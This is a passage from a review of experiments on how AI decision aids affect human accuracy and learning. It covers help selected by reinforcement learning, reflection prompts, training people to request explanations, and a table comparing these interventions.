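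The researchers first recorded how 142 people did on a similar exercise task when the type of help varied almost at random. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software works out which actions lead to the highest reward. The reward was

(1 − λ) · p + λ · d

where p measures success on the current question and d success on the later unaided test. Setting λ to 0 makes the software choose help for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 makes it choose help for learning. It made these choices separately for people with a high and a low need for cognition.

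In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, some people received help that software had selected to improve their accuracy. They made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation, partly because the software withheld help when the AI was wrong. A system in ordinary use could withhold help in this way only to the extent that its uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

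Choosing help to improve learning mostly failed. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition scored better on the unaided test after help chosen for learning than after help chosen for accuracy (p = 0.02), but no better than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation (d = 0.06, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.48). The first difference may therefore mean that help chosen for accuracy taught them less, perhaps because withholding help also withheld useful facts. In the second experiment, which had three times as many people, help chosen for learning did not produce significantly better unaided scores than any of the other five forms of help.

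Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment offered fewer chances to learn, with 15 practice questions instead of 21. The explanations also gave facts about exercises but did not teach people how to weigh a goal against a preference, which the task required.

The experiments also cast doubt on whether a design that reduces over-reliance will teach people more. In the first, over-reliance and learning were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.008, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.12). In the second, people with a low need for cognition who saw explanations without recommendations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, in line with the meal experiment, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often too. Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.04), and the difference in learning was not significant when the researchers compared all six forms of help together. The explanations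 for wrong recommendations contained true facts about exercise, so people could learn something useful even when they reached the wrong answer.

A further weakness of help on request is that it may do little for people who are not inclined to use it. In the recorded data, people with a high need for cognition clicked to see the AI's suggestion 52% of the time, and those with a low need for cognition 21%. Not seeing the suggestion can protect people from wrong advice, but it also means they miss corrections.

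### Questions that prompt reflection

A system can also prompt people to examine their reasoning. In 2023, Abdel-Karim and colleagues followed up their experiment with the lung specialist by studying how physicians reflect when they diagnose X-rays with a machine-learning system. They analysed the physicians' comments while working, their performance and their survey answers. Physicians reflected more critically when they thought the system's output conflicted with their own view, and more superficially when they thought it matched.

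This supports the idea that contradictions are a good opportunity to learn. It also suggests that people give the least thought to mistakes they share with the machine, because no contradiction draws attention to them. Prompts that appear only after a disagreement would not help with these shared mistakes.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider set of prompts, with ten types of question. It combines questions that teachers use in Socratic discussion with those that users commonly ask about AI systems. Some concern the patient's data, such as when a patient had spinal surgery, or where on the spine, if the record doesn't show this. Others concern the recommendation, such as whether the diagnosis follows from a particular symptom or whether another treatment would suit the patient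 better. Still others concern the doctor's assumptions, the patient's wishes or the consequences of the decision.

Questions about assumptions could help counter overconfidence, and questions about alternatives could help counter inertia. The chess experts in the previous section kept looking back at the familiar move while they searched for a better one. People told only to think again might likewise keep returning to a familiar answer, so asking about a specific feature they have neglected ("Does the edge of the nodule matter more than its size?") seems more promising.

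So far, there is little evidence that such questions work. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of a claim better when the system phrased its explanation as a question. Fischer and colleagues asked for opinions on their own questions but did not test whether they improve decisions or learning. An orthopaedic surgeon, an orthopaedic researcher and several education researchers found the questions useful, though one of them said the samples were close to what teachers already ask themselves.

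### Teaching people how to use the machine

Training can change how people use a system. People who have experienced a machine's failures check it more. But physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong advice, and a tutorial that corrected people's estimates of their own scores did not significantly improve their accuracy. Paying people for accuracy made them only slightly more cautious about an AI's answers to questions about films.

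A more promising aim may be to teach people to ask for explanations instead of answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several randomised experiments in which how people used an assistant seemed to affect their learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, which raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

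Shen and Tamkin (2026) found the opposite average effect among professional software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster. Screen recordings again showed that people who engaged with the assistant tended to learn more than those who delegated work to it. In a third experiment, by Barcaui (2025), 120 people studied either with unrestricted access to a chatbot or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, those with the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower.

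As in the fraction experiments, people in the first two of these studies chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. A trainer could test whether the habit itself helps by giving everyone the same assistant and teaching a randomly chosen half to ask for explanations before answers. If that half does better on a test without the assistant, the advice is worth giving. Because of this uncertainty, the table leaves out training and covers only changes to the system.

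| Change | Obstacle it acts on | Effect while the machine is available | Effect on an unaided test | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Automation bias | More accurate diagnoses in one experiment with physicians, little or no overall gain in others | No clear gain over seeing the machine's answer first | Attachment to the first answer, and lower opinions of the advice |
| Waiting for help or asking for it | Automation bias | Less over-reliance, same overall accuracy | Not tested | Delay, complexity and unused help |
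| Contrast with a likely mistake | Overconfidence and inertia | Same accuracy and same over-reliance as ordinary explanations | 47% right, against 39% with ordinary explanations | Needs records of people's usual choices, and can defend a wrong answer |
| Explanation without a recommendation | Automation bias | Better answers than without help, but more over-reliance in some people | More learning in the meal experiment, and in some people in the exercise experiment | People may work out the machine's wrong answer for themselves |
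| Help chosen for learning | Automation bias | Usually less accurate than help chosen for accuracy | No gain over always showing a recommendation and an explanation | Gives up some immediate accuracy |
| Questions that prompt reflection | Overconfidence and inertia | Experts expect a benefit, but the full set is untested | Not tested | Time spent answering them |
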